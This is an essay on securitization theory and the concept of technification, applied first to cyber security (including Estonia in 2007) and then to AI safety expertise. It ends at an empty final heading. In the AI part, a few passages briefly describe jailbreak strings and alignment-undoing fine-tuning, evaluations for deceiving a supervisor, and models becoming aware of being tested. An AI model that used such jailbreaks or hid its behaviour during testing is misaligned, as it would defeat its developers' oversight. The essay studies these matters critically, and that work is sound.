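# Technification of Security and AI Safety Expertise

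## Securitization theory and the 2009 article on cyber security

In security studies, the field that examines threats and how states and societies respond to them, technification means presenting an issue as one that only technical experts can resolve, on the assumption that the goal they serve is politically neutral. Lene Hansen, a political scientist at the University of Copenhagen, and Helen Nissenbaum, who works on the ethics of information technology and was then at New York University, introduced the term in *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School* (2009), which explains how cyber security became a matter of national defence. The article does not discuss AI safety. Applying the concept there is an inference that rests on securitization theory, the older theory that Hansen and Nissenbaum set out to extend.

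### Security as a speech act

That theory comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of scholars around Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, whose main joint statement is the 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. The School began from language, whereas older approaches treated security as a condition that a state enjoys to a greater or lesser degree. The philosopher J. L. Austin had observed that some utterances perform an action rather than merely describe something. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) gives his examples of saying "I do" at a wedding and naming a ship. Wæver (1995), in *Securitization and Desecuritization*, argued that saying "security" is also such an act. A state representative who says it moves a development into a special area and claims a right to use whatever means are necessary to block it.

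Britain's decision to join the invasion of Iraq in 2003 illustrates the parts of a securitization. The securitizing actor, the person who declares the threat, was the prime minister, Tony Blair. The threat was the stock of weapons of mass destruction that Saddam Hussein supposedly held. The referent object, the thing to be protected, was Britain and its allies, and the exceptional measure was war. Blair also needed an audience to accept his claim, because without acceptance there is only an attempt at securitization. He faced two audiences. According to research by Paul Roe, which the review article *‘Securitization’ revisited* discusses, the British public withheld its moral support but Parliament formally agreed, and the invasion went ahead. The weapons were never found. Securitization theory studies how people come to accept something as a threat, which can happen when the danger is not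 real and can fail to happen when it is.

Critics have found the theory weakest in its treatment of the audience. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde wrote that an issue is securitized only if the audience accepts it as such, but they said little about who belongs to the audience or how a researcher would recognise acceptance. Wæver has conceded that the term needs a better definition. Mark Salter proposed distinguishing popular, elite, technocratic and scientific audiences, each with its own expectations of a speaker. A warning may then persuade officials and scientists while barely reaching the general public. Other scholars, sometimes labelled the Paris School, study the daily work of police officers, border guards and database managers instead of speeches. Their evidence suggests that security measures often grow out of routine work and ordinary laws, without a dramatic declaration or a state of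 emergency. It is therefore harder to tell whether an issue has been securitized than the Iraq case suggests.

### From nonpoliticized to securitized, and back

The 1998 book places public issues on a range with three positions. Nonpoliticized issues are at one end, where the state does not deal with them and nobody debates them in public. Politicized issues, in the middle, are part of public policy, so governments must make decisions and spend money on them. Securitized issues are at the other end. Leaders handle these issues quickly, outside normal debate, and sometimes by breaking legal and social rules they would otherwise have to follow.

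Hansen and Nissenbaum pointed out that the first position, nonpoliticized, is practically empty. An issue hardly counts as public unless it either falls under some policy or has come to the public's attention, and states regulate almost everything to some extent. They therefore redefined nonpoliticized issues as those that attract little political or media attention and that the people in charge settle through consensual, technical measures. The shape of electrical plugs would be an example. Politicized issues are those that politicians and the press watch closely and on which people defend rival policies, though without the urgency of a threat to survival.

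Under the amended theory, an issue can leave political debate either by being treated as an emergency or by being treated as a matter for technical management.

Wæver preferred to move issues from emergency back into politics, which he called desecuritization. One reason was that the word "security", because of its history, carries connotations of war and national defence. Using it for environmental damage, for example, frames the problem in terms of threat and defence and gives the state a leading role, which may not suit the problem. Another reason was that those who run a state can declare almost any challenge a security problem and thereby gain control over it. Wæver compared their opponents' position to playing a game in which the other side can change the rules at will.

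Wæver was thinking of Cold War Europe, where the governments of the East treated nearly all contact between their societies and the West as a possible threat to their survival. Dissidents and Western negotiators therefore tried to bring about change without provoking a security response. The détente policies of the 1970s and 1980s worked partly by reassuring those governments so that they would treat more questions as ordinary politics. Wæver summed up the aim as "less security, more politics!" The slogan makes sense only because he did not regard security and insecurity as opposites. People face a security problem in both conditions, and the difference is whether anyone has an answer to it. He thought it better if nobody needed to treat the matter as a security problem at all.

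This preference has exceptions. Hansen (2012), in *Reconstructing desecuritisation*, stresses that Wæver rejected any universal rule and allowed that some prospects are worrying enough for a responsible person to securitize them. Hansen also suggests reserving "desecuritization" for a return to open political debate. When an issue moves from emergency to technical administration, it is no longer treated as an emergency, but the public still has no say in the contestable choices it involves.

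Macrosecuritization is a later term that matters for AI. Buzan and Waever (2009), in *Macrosecuritization and security constellations*, use it for securitization above the level of individual states, as when somebody declares a threat to all humanity.

### Why cyber security got a sector of its own

The School sorts security issues into five sectors: military, political, economic, societal and environmental, with religion later proposed as another. Each sector is an analytical lens with its own typical threats, referent objects and "grammar", the characteristic way in which speakers connect them. In 1998 Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde considered computer security as a possible sector and rejected it. They knew that the Pentagon was describing hackers as a catastrophic danger to critical infrastructure, but they judged that this attempt at securitization had "no cascading effects on other security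 issues" and so did not call for separate theory.

Hansen and Nissenbaum thought that later events had made this judgement out of date. They cited institutional evidence first. President Clinton had set up a Commission on Critical Infrastructure Protection in 1996, the Department of Homeland Security gave cyber security a prominent place, President Bush issued a National Strategy to Secure Cyberspace in 2003, and a NATO-backed cyber defence centre opened in Estonia in 2008. If securitization succeeds when an audience accepts the threat and acts on it, these developments look like success. They are weaker evidence of exceptional measures, since governments also produce commissions and strategies for politicized issues.

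The second argument is that by 2009 cyber security affected all the other sectors, so the point about cascading effects was no longer a reason to leave it out. Armed forces relied on digital technology. Governments in China, Singapore and Myanmar justified internet controls by appealing to national culture and regime safety. Companies wanted smooth digital transactions, citizens wanted privacy and governments wanted surveillance, and each described what it wanted as a kind of security.

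The field began with technical concerns. Hansen and Nissenbaum note that most computer scientists talk about security in terms of programs with few serious bugs and systems that outsiders find hard to penetrate, which the Copenhagen School would not count as security. The field began to shift towards cyber security, which Hansen and Nissenbaum describe as computer security plus securitization, when experts attached this technical talk to the language of national defence. An early instance is *Computers at Risk*, a 1991 report by an American advisory body, the Computer Science and Telecommunications Board. The report warned that a future terrorist might do more damage "with a keyboard than with a bomb", that the country's luck would soon run out, and that most people had too little experience of computer crime to grasp the danger. Hansen and Nissenbaum see two common features of securitizing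 speech in these warnings, a disaster that will come unless people act and a public that does not see it coming.

A network on its own, however, is a poor referent object. Few voters would accept emergency powers to protect servers and cables. They are persuaded by the consequences of a breakdown for something they already think worth defending, such as the state, their society or the economy. A 1996 exercise by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, illustrates this link. It imagined an attack that began in computer systems and led to looted banks, plane and train crashes, power failures at airbases and a manipulated stock market. In each case, a software failure harms someone other than the software's owner.

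Hansen and Nissenbaum used this observation to criticize an earlier analysis by Ronald Deibert, who had divided the field into four separate discourses, on national, state, private and network security. In their view, participants in the debate disagree about how to connect the same objects of security. After the attacks of September 11, for instance, American officials defended digital surveillance in the name of national security, and civil liberties groups opposed it in the name of privacy. Deibert's scheme would place these positions in separate discourses. Hansen and Nissenbaum treat them as rival accounts of what a liberal state owes to the individual, which better explains why they clashed.

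### Hypersecuritization and everyday security practices

Three forms of securitizing speech give the cyber sector its grammar. One is technification. The other two supply it with fear and with plausibility.

Buzan had coined "hypersecuritization" in 2004 for a tendency to exaggerate threats and overreact to them. Hansen and Nissenbaum dropped the exaggeration from the definition, because calling a threat exaggerated implies knowing its true size, which securitization theorists do not claim to know. They kept the term for unprecedented scenarios in which one failure almost immediately sets off others across finance, transport, power and defence. Cold War planners had never seen a nuclear exchange either, but they could judge its effects from Hiroshima and Nagasaki. People who warned of cyber disaster had no such case and relied on the analogy of an "electronic Pearl Harbor".

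Such a warning is hard to dismiss. Sceptics can say that nothing of the kind has ever happened, but those who issue the warning can reply that the stakes are too high to wait for proof, and nobody can show that the event is impossible. Speed adds to the pressure because a cascade through a network would leave almost no time for politics, whereas environmental damage mostly builds up over years.

In everyday security practices, officials and companies link the same danger to things that have happened to ordinary people, such as a virus, a stolen password or a fraudulent credit card charge. A person who has lost money this way may find it easier to believe that foreign hackers could empty the banks. The appeal also makes each computer owner responsible for a small part of the common defence. It presents owners as a hazard too, because attackers can take over a neglected computer and use it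 against others without the owner noticing. Some FBI officials even suggested that computer owners should need a licence, as drivers do. Nuclear strategy made no comparable appeal to everyday experience, because its scenarios were about the end of everyday life.

It is uncertain how widely the scheme applies. Hansen and Nissenbaum drew most of their material from the United States, tested the scheme on one case, the 2007 cyber attacks on Estonia, and acknowledged that this gives the analysis a Western and liberal slant. They found the three forms, and above all their interplay, especially striking in cyber security, but did not claim that the forms occur only there. Researchers can therefore look for them in other fields, as long as their method could also show that the forms are absent.

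### Basic terms of AI safety

AI safety is the research and practical work that aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. The harm might come from misuse, from failures a system's makers did not foresee, or from a system that pursues aims its makers never intended and resists correction. The most extreme risks are existential, which the survey *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) defines as threats that could cause the collapse of modern civilisation or the extinction of humanity. It also reports that AI experts and public figures have endorsed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In the School's vocabulary, the referent object of that statement is humanity.

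AI safety has no professional licence and no standard degree. The term "AI safety experts" usually covers researchers at the companies that build the most capable models, academic computer scientists, staff at independent testing organisations, and specialists in government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute. Some trained in philosophy or public policy. The field's boundaries are disputed, because people who study discrimination, surveillance or working conditions also deal with harm from AI but often call their subject AI ethics.

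Much of the experts' practical work consists of model evaluations, structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. To test a worrying ability, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, evaluators write tasks that require it and let the model attempt them, often with tools and repeated tries. They then compare the results with a threshold or with the work of human specialists. To test a tendency, they might build a situation in which deceiving a supervisor would help the model finish its task, and observe what it does. A high score on an ability test is fairly good evidence that the model has the ability, but a low score is harder to interpret because better instructions or more computing time might have improved the result.

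A company safety framework ties such tests to decisions. In it, a developer states in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous, how its staff will check for them, and what they will do if a model reaches a threshold: tighten security, restrict access, or withhold the model. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published an early and influential framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. Companies generally set these thresholds themselves and can revise them.

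## How technification takes an issue out of political debate

Cyber security gave computer scientists more authority than experts have on most other security issues. Hansen and Nissenbaum trace this authority partly to the threat being hypothetical. There had been no digital disaster to learn from, so people turned to specialists to find out what might happen. Few others could judge, because computer security is hard to master. Hansen and Nissenbaum say that even their colleagues in security studies often lack the knowledge. New technologies also brought new methods of attack so quickly that an outsider would have struggled to keep up.

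Armed forces and companies widened the gap by keeping much of the evidence secret. Computer scientists disagreed about which attacks were likely, and members of the public who followed their arguments learned mainly that much was withheld or unknown and that some damage estimates were greatly inflated or understated for strategic reasons. This made it easy to combine extreme threats with extreme promises. The American cyber security strategy of 2003 warned of rapidly growing dangers, then looked forward to computers as dependable as "turning on the lights or the water". Yet computer scientists consistently said that some insecurity is built into computer systems and that better programming cannot remove it. The government was using the authority of computer science to promise more than computer scientists did.

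Hansen and Nissenbaum call this authority epistemic, meaning that it rests on what people believe the experts know. In cyber security, it extended to events that nobody had ever seen. The political scientist Jef Huysmans had described most security experts as invisible, but computer scientists used their authority to address a general audience. Politicians and the press were already describing cyber threats as a matter of national security, which led people to listen to the experts, and the experts' warnings in turn made that description more believable.

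### Making the issue technical and the goal neutral

Technification, like securitization, is something people do with words. It differs from ordinary expert advice because the speaker assumes nobody could object to the goal on political grounds.

Suppose a government wants to monitor internet traffic for signs of an attack. An engineer can say which kind of monitoring would catch the most attacks. Whether citizens should accept the monitoring depends on how much they value privacy and how far they trust the government, and engineers have no special knowledge of either. If everyone involved describes the question as how best to secure the network, somebody still chooses between security and privacy, but the description hides that choice.

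Dunn Cavelty, Eriksen and Scharte (2023), in *Making cyber security more resilient*, explain why the goal of cyber security is rarely neutral. Power grids and payment systems count as critical because a society values what they do, and people value different things. Measures that protect the state can harm part of its population, and a focus on large systems can hide differences in how individuals experience and cope with digital threats. The researchers therefore propose treating cyber security as a "social problem + technology" rather than a technical problem with humans added, and they call for public debate about whom it is for.

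Securitization strengthens the experts' position, since an issue on which survival depends seems too important to leave to amateurs. Experts can then become securitizing actors themselves, with an advantage over politicians. A minister who warns of an attack may want votes or a bigger budget, whereas the same warning from a computer scientist can pass for a finding. Hansen and Nissenbaum observe that these experts set themselves apart from the "politicking" of politicians. Politicians also benefit, because they can link their choice of threats and enemies to an apparently neutral technology. Hansen and Nissenbaum write that securitization can "hide" its political roots behind technical language.

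Their historical example is computer security. Most writers on cyber security date the securitization of digital technology to the years after the Cold War. The historian Paul Edwards had shown that computing and Cold War security thinking were closely linked much earlier, but technical language had largely obscured this history.

Technical skill alone does not give someone authority. A hacker may know as much about a system's weaknesses as a university researcher. Policymakers and journalists in the West once saw hackers as apolitical youths who enjoyed breaking codes, but later described them as thieves, vandals or terrorists. The expert's authority therefore depended partly on a non-technical distinction between good and bad uses of the same knowledge.

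### The double move

Hansen and Nissenbaum conclude that cyber securitizations are especially powerful because they involve a "double move out of the political realm". One move makes the issue an emergency, which leaves little time for debate, and the other makes it a matter of technical management, which few people seem competent to debate.

A claim of emergency is harder to oppose when it is combined with technification. When a government openly claims exceptional powers, opponents can see what it is doing and have something definite to attack. If the same measure takes the form of a technical requirement, they may not notice it, and those who do must learn a good deal before anyone will take their objections seriously. In *Hyper‐Securitization, Everyday Security Practice and Technification*, Dunn Cavelty and Egloff (2021) found that Swiss cyber security politics contained all three forms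 identified by Hansen and Nissenbaum (hypersecuritization, everyday security practices and technification), with technification dominant at the time. They regard its dominance as a serious challenge for democracy because people with less technical expertise find it very hard to contest decisions.

Alarming speeches may stop once technical administrators take over, but Hansen and Nissenbaum warn against mistaking this for desecuritization. The experts may still work from the same list of threats and enemies.

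### Why environmental experts look more political

Other security fields rely on experts too. Debates about environmental security depend on the reliability of predictions about global warming, resource depletion and population growth, and military debates involve the technicalities of surveillance and missile defence. Hansen and Nissenbaum nevertheless think technification gained a more privileged place in cyber security than anywhere else.

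"Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School" explains the contrast between computer security and environmental security by the relationship between experts and their audience. In environmental debates, the audience is assumed to know more, and rival camps have repeatedly disputed the evidence in public, so many people see at least some environmental experts as political actors. Computer scientists had mostly kept their image as objective specialists when the paper was published. The paper adds that computer security is not objectively more technical or less political than environmental science, and that the standing of experts in either field can change. It offers no survey evidence of how the public saw either group, so the comparison is best read as a plausible suggestion.

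If the suggestion is right, open dispute over evidence works against technification, whether or not the dispute is well founded. A campaign that cast doubt on sound research would also make the researchers look political, so a less technified debate is not necessarily better informed.

### Estonia in 2007

Hansen and Nissenbaum tested their scheme on a case that began in spring 2007, when the Estonian authorities moved a monument to Soviet sacrifices in the Second World War from a park in central Tallinn to a military graveyard farther out. Many ethnic Russians in Estonia took this as a threat to their cultural and political status, while ethnic Estonians saw the monument as a relic of Soviet occupation. In the large demonstrations that followed, one person died, 100 were injured and the police arrested 1,300.

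The conflict then spread to the internet in April and May, when attackers flooded Estonian websites with so many requests that the sites stopped working. The targets included the sites of the president, parliament, several government agencies, news media and the two largest banks. Somebody also published a forged apology in the prime minister's name. The defence minister spoke of "a national security situation", the chairman of the country's cyber defence committee called the attacks a kind of terrorism, and *The New York Times* described them as the first real war in cyberspace. Linnar Viik, a government IT consultant, also presented the attacks as a matter of national survival, saying that the network was part of Estonia's independence and that the attackers were trying to send the country back to the Stone Age.

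Press reports were full of technical statements. Newspapers wrote that the attacks had come from about 50 countries, among them the United States, China, Vietnam, Egypt and Peru, and one reported that they had infected up to a quarter of the world's computers. Hansen and Nissenbaum put the word "facts" in quotation marks when they discuss these reports. The figures made a local conflict look global, and hardly any reader could have checked them.

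The paper identifies two ways in which this account took politics out of the conflict. First, the government never mentioned to the international press any complaints that Russian Estonians may have had, and once it had described the hackers as terrorists, their actions could have no legitimate political purpose. Second, the talk of terrorist hacking combined securitization with technification, which cut short political discussion of the memorial and the position of the Russian minority and left computer experts to design defences and trace the offenders.

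This evidence comes mainly from British and American newspapers. It shows how the Estonian government presented the conflict abroad, which was the study's focus because the government was appealing largely to foreign audiences. It shows much less about debate inside Estonia, where large crowds had just taken to the streets over the memorial.

The appeal succeeded only partly abroad. Estonian officials wanted their NATO allies to regard the attacks as an assault on the country's sovereignty, which could have brought in Article 5, the treaty clause under which an attack on one member counts as an attack on all. The allies did not agree, and Estonia's defence minister, Jaak Aaviksoo, complained that NATO did not define cyber attacks as "a clear military action". But NATO, the European Union and the Pentagon sent cyber security teams, and over the following year NATO adopted a cyber defence policy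 that extended to its members' open networks as well as its own encrypted ones.

One obstacle was the technical difficulty of tracing the attacks. Estonian officials said they had traced the first round to internet addresses in the Russian president's administration, and the foreign minister publicly accused Russia. Russian officials denied it, saying professional hackers could have used those addresses to damage relations between the two countries. The second round came through hijacked computers, which further hid its origin. Some observers suspected criminals who had rented time on large servers, and others suspected volunteers following instructions on Russian websites. No generally accepted evidence linked the attacks to the Russian state, and NATO and the European Union distanced themselves from the accusation.

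The damage was also too small to be called a war. The attackers had not got into the systems that run electricity, energy or traffic, and shutting down a bank's online services for an hour bore little resemblance to an invasion. James Andrew Lewis, director of the technology programme at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, dismissed the idea that the attacks had brought Estonia to its knees, saying it was time to "stop sniffing glue".

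Hansen and Nissenbaum treat these as difficulties for the Estonian securitization, but the difficulties also show a risk of technification, since a government that rests its case on technical evidence can lose the case when that evidence is insufficient. Relying on experts meant fewer people could join the argument, but it also gave specialists like Lewis the standing to contradict ministers. The allied governments still decided whether this was a military attack.

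### Four marks of technification

The four marks below are a reading of Hansen and Nissenbaum's article, which does not provide a checklist. Each is worded so that a researcher could find it either present or missing.

1. Speakers say that the issue needs knowledge the public lacks. They must use this as a reason for leaving the decision to experts, because many subjects are difficult without being closed to outsiders.
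2. Speakers treat the goal as agreed. The mark is missing if they set out competing goals and ask who should choose between them.
3. Experts declare the threat while disclaiming politics. Experts who campaign openly as one side in a political dispute do not fit, and neither do those who only supply information for a minister's warning.
4. Open dispute shrinks. Fewer people outside the expert group contest the goals, the costs or the question of who decides. If parliaments, courts and newspapers argue about these things more than before, the mark is missing.

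A researcher can find claims about knowledge, goals and politics in documents and interviews. Showing that these claims reduced dispute requires a comparison over time, because people may talk in a technifying way without convincing anyone, just as a leader may declare an emergency that the audience does not accept. Estonia only partly shows these signs of technification. The press coverage relied heavily on specialist knowledge, and the government's account left out the minority's grievances, but ministers issued many of the main warnings and the allies openly disagreed about what had happened.

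The marks of technification don't show whether a danger is real. Sean Lawson's *Beyond Cyber-Doom* takes up that question, using evidence from military history, the history of technology and disaster research to conclude that the usual doom scenarios are unrealistic. The debate could have been just as technified if the scenarios had been realistic. An expert may be right that a hospital's computers have a dangerous flaw and still be wrong to present the choice between closing wards and accepting the risk as purely technical.

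### Criticism from cyber security studies

Besides the Western bias of their material, Hansen and Nissenbaum acknowledged that the theory can be used to identify a threat only when someone states it. People living under a repressive government may put themselves in greater danger by speaking, a problem Hansen had earlier called "silent security". She and Nissenbaum thought that researchers studying countries such as China, Belarus and Burma would need to look for other expressions of insecurity, for instance in what people do online. They expected technification to matter in such places too, though perhaps in a different form.

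Later critics doubted that studying speeches is the right approach, even in open societies. In *Actor-Network Theory of Cyber-Security*, Balzacq and Dunn Cavelty (2012) called the existing critical studies, including the 2009 article, analytically "thin" and said they concentrated on prominent American figures and mostly ignored the technology. Their list of those who help to produce cyber security includes programmers, support staff, company executives, standards bodies and ordinary users, with politicians last. They also noticed that governments that used alarming language often went on to choose normal policies, which counts against treating such language as a reliable sign of exceptional measures.

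*Cybersecurity in practice* (Pijnenburg Muller, 2024) gives a detailed example of how security is made through routine work. It draws on fieldwork between 2018 and 2023, including observation inside cyber security organisations in Norway, the United States and Britain. The study examines the Cyber Kill Chain, a method that the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin published in 2010. The method divides an attack into stages so that analysts can recognise and block each one. It came out of American military thinking about how to find and strike targets, and according to Pijnenburg Muller it carried a military way of reasoning into everyday computer defence. It gives analysts ready-made categories of threat and suggested responses. The head of a European computer emergency team described it in an interview as "a way of thinking". Analysts who use it may be deciding what counts as dangerous without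 any public declaration.

This is a problem for defining technification as a speech act. Hansen and Nissenbaum's concept does draw attention to experts, which is one reason Dunn Cavelty draws on their article in *Cybersecurity between Hypersecuritization and Technological Routine* to argue for studying speech and practice together. She places cyber security politics on a continuum between alarm and routine, and points out that specialised officials, consultants and other experts often settle what is "true" about a threat before politicians discuss it. Vuori (2025) notes in *Securitization as a context-changing speech act* that securitization scholars are still divided between a "philosophical" reading centred on speech acts and a "sociological" one. Looking for technification only in speeches would miss cases in which a working method or a technical standard had already settled the matter.

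Scholars also disagree about what makes technification harmful. Hansen and Nissenbaum worried mainly that it lends authority to frightening scenarios. Lacy and Prince, in *Securitization and the Global Politics of Cybersecurity*, add that experts may overlook dangers or choose to ignore them, particularly when their organisations are pursuing speed and low costs. Their example is the ransomware attack of May 2017, in which malicious software locked computers in Britain's National Health Service. Some hospital trusts had not followed earlier security recommendations, and the service had to cancel 6,900 appointments. One expert told Lacy and Prince about feeling like a catastrophist in one organisation and an optimist in another. Outsiders without access to such organisations cannot tell which dangers the people inside have decided to ignore.

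An issue may stay out of political debate even when more kinds of people join the discussion. *Cybersecurity and the politics of knowledge production* (Cristiano, Kurowska and colleagues, 2024) describes a field that now includes diplomats, activists and scholars from many disciplines alongside computer scientists and military strategists. It finds that people in the field still tend to judge knowledge by whether it is technical, ready to apply and useful to the state. Researchers without a technical background often depend on officials and other practitioners for access, sometimes under conditions of secrecy, which gives them a reason to accept these practitioners' definition of the problem.

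## Where AI safety expertise fits the concept

Research that explicitly calls AI safety a case of technification is hard to find. The nearest studies start from other parts of securitization theory or criticise technical framing in general, so applying Hansen and Nissenbaum's concept to AI safety experts rests mostly on inference. A reader can check the experts' writing for three of the four marks of technification: whether they say the decision needs knowledge the public lacks, whether they treat the goal as agreed, and whether they declare a threat while disclaiming politics. Checking for the fourth, a decline in open dispute, requires a comparison over time.

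### Experts who speak for humanity

Experts have issued some of the best-known warnings about AI, whereas in Estonia many of the main warnings came from ministers. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Leading AI researchers signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement contains no evidence or argument, so readers who accept it do so mainly because of who signed it. It therefore depends heavily on epistemic authority.

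Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, compared such statements with official ones. They collected 25 texts from the American debate, written by government bodies, technical and scientific organisations, and the press. They labelled passages with 30 codes, such as "risk", "regulation" and "adversary", and counted how often each code appeared and which ones appeared together. To interpret the counts, they distinguished two kinds of security language, threat and risk. Threat language describes a direct danger to something's survival, often from a named adversary, and justifies exceptional measures. Risk language describes conditions that could lead to harm and justifies precautions.

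The government texts differed in emphasis. President Biden's 2023 Executive Order on AI mostly used risk language, and "regulation" made up 20.32% of its codings, compared with 3.34% in the 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on AI, a body set up to advise the President and Congress. "Militarization" made up 1.60% of codings in the order and 10.67% in the commission's report, which mentioned China 696 times.

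These percentages partly reflect each document's subject. A commission on national security will write about armed forces even if it doesn't want exceptional measures. The highest share of "militarization" that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells report, 43.7%, comes from a background paper by the Congressional Research Service, which explains policy issues to legislators. They also suggest that threat language was more common under President Trump's first administration and risk language under Biden's, but call this inconclusive because they had too few texts to compare.

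Most of the scientific and technical texts were written on behalf of humanity as a whole, which makes them cases of macrosecuritization. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells place the extinction statement on the threat side because it names a danger to human survival and compares it to nuclear war. They place the International Dialogues on AI Safety on the risk side. The Dialogues are meetings at which senior scientists from China, the West and elsewhere agree on joint statements, and the study covers those from Oxford, Beijing and Venice in 2023 and 2024. The Beijing statement also warned of catastrophic or even existential risks, but added that, combined with technical research, "a prudent international governance regime could mitigate most of the risks from AI".

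The line between these two is debatable. The extinction statement proposes no particular measure, exceptional or ordinary, and governments deal with pandemics largely through health departments. The statement is also only one sentence long, which gives a researcher little to code. The clearer difference is that the Dialogues recommend what governments should do. Leaving this out of the extinction statement probably made it easier for people with different politics to sign.

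The study cannot show how common either kind of language is, because the authors chose the 25 texts by hand, looking for influential speakers, and took the press articles mainly from CNN and *The New York Times*. Some technical writers did not fit the pattern. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who founded an AI investment firm, wrote a widely read 2024 essay that presented the "free world" as the thing to protect and China as a rival. Both authors work for the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, which supported the research and has an interest in how governments treat such dangers.

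Even with these limits, the study supports part of the comparison with cyber security. Experts act as securitizing actors in AI, and speaking for humanity helps make their goal look neutral, since hardly anyone will argue for extinction. People can still disagree about what to give up to reduce the risk. Slower development might delay new medicines, and strict rules might suit large companies that can afford to comply.

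The evidence that experts disclaim politics is weaker. A call for an international governance regime is openly political. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also describe scientists and politicians competing for epistemic authority on AI, which suggests that politicians have not simply deferred to scientists.

Commentators also disagree about whether experts use their knowledge as a reason to keep the decision for themselves. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, accuses technology "prophets" of presenting godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it. That would be a strong case of technification. But Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, a leading AI company, said something close to the opposite in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he wrote that the risks depend on the people who build AI and on "the societies that govern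 it". Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Amodei also used the essay to warn against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves. Amodei has a commercial interest in what the rules say, but by asking for legislation he is still asking somebody else to decide.

### What alignment and testing can establish

Technification may be easier to find in routine work than in public warnings. In *Security practices in AI development*, Spelda and Stritecky (2025) asked why people trust claims that large language models are safe. They argue that the tools behind these claims cannot guarantee safety, but that using them publicly and repeatedly makes the claims acceptable.

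Their main example of a tool is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of aligning a model, or fitting its behaviour to what people want. First, people write good answers to a set of prompts, and developers train the model to imitate these answers. People then rank several answers to the same prompt, and a second model, called the reward model, learns from the rankings to predict which answers people would prefer. Finally, the reward model scores new answers from the main model, and developers train the main model further to produce answers that score higher.

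Spelda and Stritecky describe reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's rankings of its outputs, as a way of adapting the model to a task. It would guarantee safety only if the rankings led to the removal of every unsafe ability the model picked up from its original training data. They argue that nobody can promise this, because the people doing the ranking make mistakes and contradict one another, the reward model may learn the wrong pattern from their choices, and no set of prompts covers everything a general-purpose model can do.

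Developers look for the remaining gaps by red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers. To explain why this cannot find every gap, Spelda and Stritecky borrow an argument about ordinary software from the philosophers John Symons and Jack Horner. Each point where a program can branch two ways may double the number of paths through it, so a program with 40 such points in a row can have more than a trillion (2<sup>40</sup>) paths. Testers can try only a small sample. To infer from it how reliable the whole program is, they must assume something about how errors are spread over the untested paths. A language model poses the same problem, because its future users will write prompts that no tester thought of.

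The gaps are also easy to exploit. The article cites research in which an automated search found strings of text that made several models answer requests they should have refused. In another study, further training on fewer than 100 examples undid a model's alignment. Filters on a model's inputs and outputs make such attacks harder but do not fully prevent them.

Developers still have to answer governments and customers who want assurance. According to Spelda and Stritecky, companies respond with the kind of risk-management routines that the security scholar Didier Bigo described in fields such as migration and counter-terrorism. These routines allow the people who run them to make claims about safety and danger. A company aligns its model, tests it, fixes the problems testers find and tests it again. It then announces that it is preparing responsibly for more capable systems, tacitly admits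 that present methods fall short, and promises research to improve them.

This is close to the technification that Dunn Cavelty and others would look for in practice as well as in speech. The routine also contains a political choice that is easy to miss. When people rank the same answers differently, somebody must decide whose ranking counts or how to combine the rankings. Spelda and Stritecky point to evidence that the preferences used to train reward models represent only some social groups. Companies have experimented with asking members of the public, but Spelda and Stritecky found no satisfactory account of how this choice is made for commercial models.

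One weakness in their argument is that a guarantee is a very high standard. Regulators approve aircraft and medicines on evidence that also falls short of proof. Tests that catch most dangerous behaviour are useful even if some gets through, and the political question is how much remaining risk people should accept. It is also hard to show that the routines made the public or regulators believe the claims. People may have trusted a company's reputation, or found the product useful and not thought much about its safety.

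Developers have since become more open about the limits of testing. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, predicted "further degradation" in the main methods of checking alignment and said that models would become more aware of being tested (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*). Such a public warning gives outsiders a reason to question the company's next safety claim.

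### The International AI Safety Report

Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, makes a related criticism of the International AI Safety Report, the field's most official document, in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025). The report reviews research on the risks of general-purpose AI and ways to reduce them. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and 96 experts worked on the first edition, published in January 2025.

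Dobbe writes from system safety, a discipline that has studied accidents involving software for decades and treats safety as a result of how technology, people, organisations and rules work together. Suppose a hospital uses an AI model to decide which patients a doctor should see first. The model might do well in every test and still contribute to a death because the ward has too few nurses to notice its mistakes, a problem that better testing of the model would not fix. Dobbe argues that the dominant technical framing hides such causes and so hinders public discussion and policy. He acknowledges that the International AI Safety Report recognises a need for system safety methods, but he wants non-technical factors to be part of the analysis from the start.

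The newest edition, published in February 2026, describes its role as limited to giving policymakers a shared scientific basis for their decisions, and it does not recommend particular policies. It also describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may adopt measures that do not work, while those that wait for better evidence may leave people exposed to harm. It does not say which mistake is worse.

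This restraint only partly fits the concept of technification. Experts who describe serious dangers but decline to recommend policies keep their distance from politics, much as Hansen and Nissenbaum's computer scientists did. But they also leave the decision to governments, whereas under technification they would claim it for people with technical knowledge. Dobbe's criticism still holds in one respect, because a review that recommends nothing still affects policy through what it covers, and a focus on general-purpose AI leaves less room for simpler systems, such as those officials use to look for benefit fraud.

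### OpenAI's proposal to limit superintelligence

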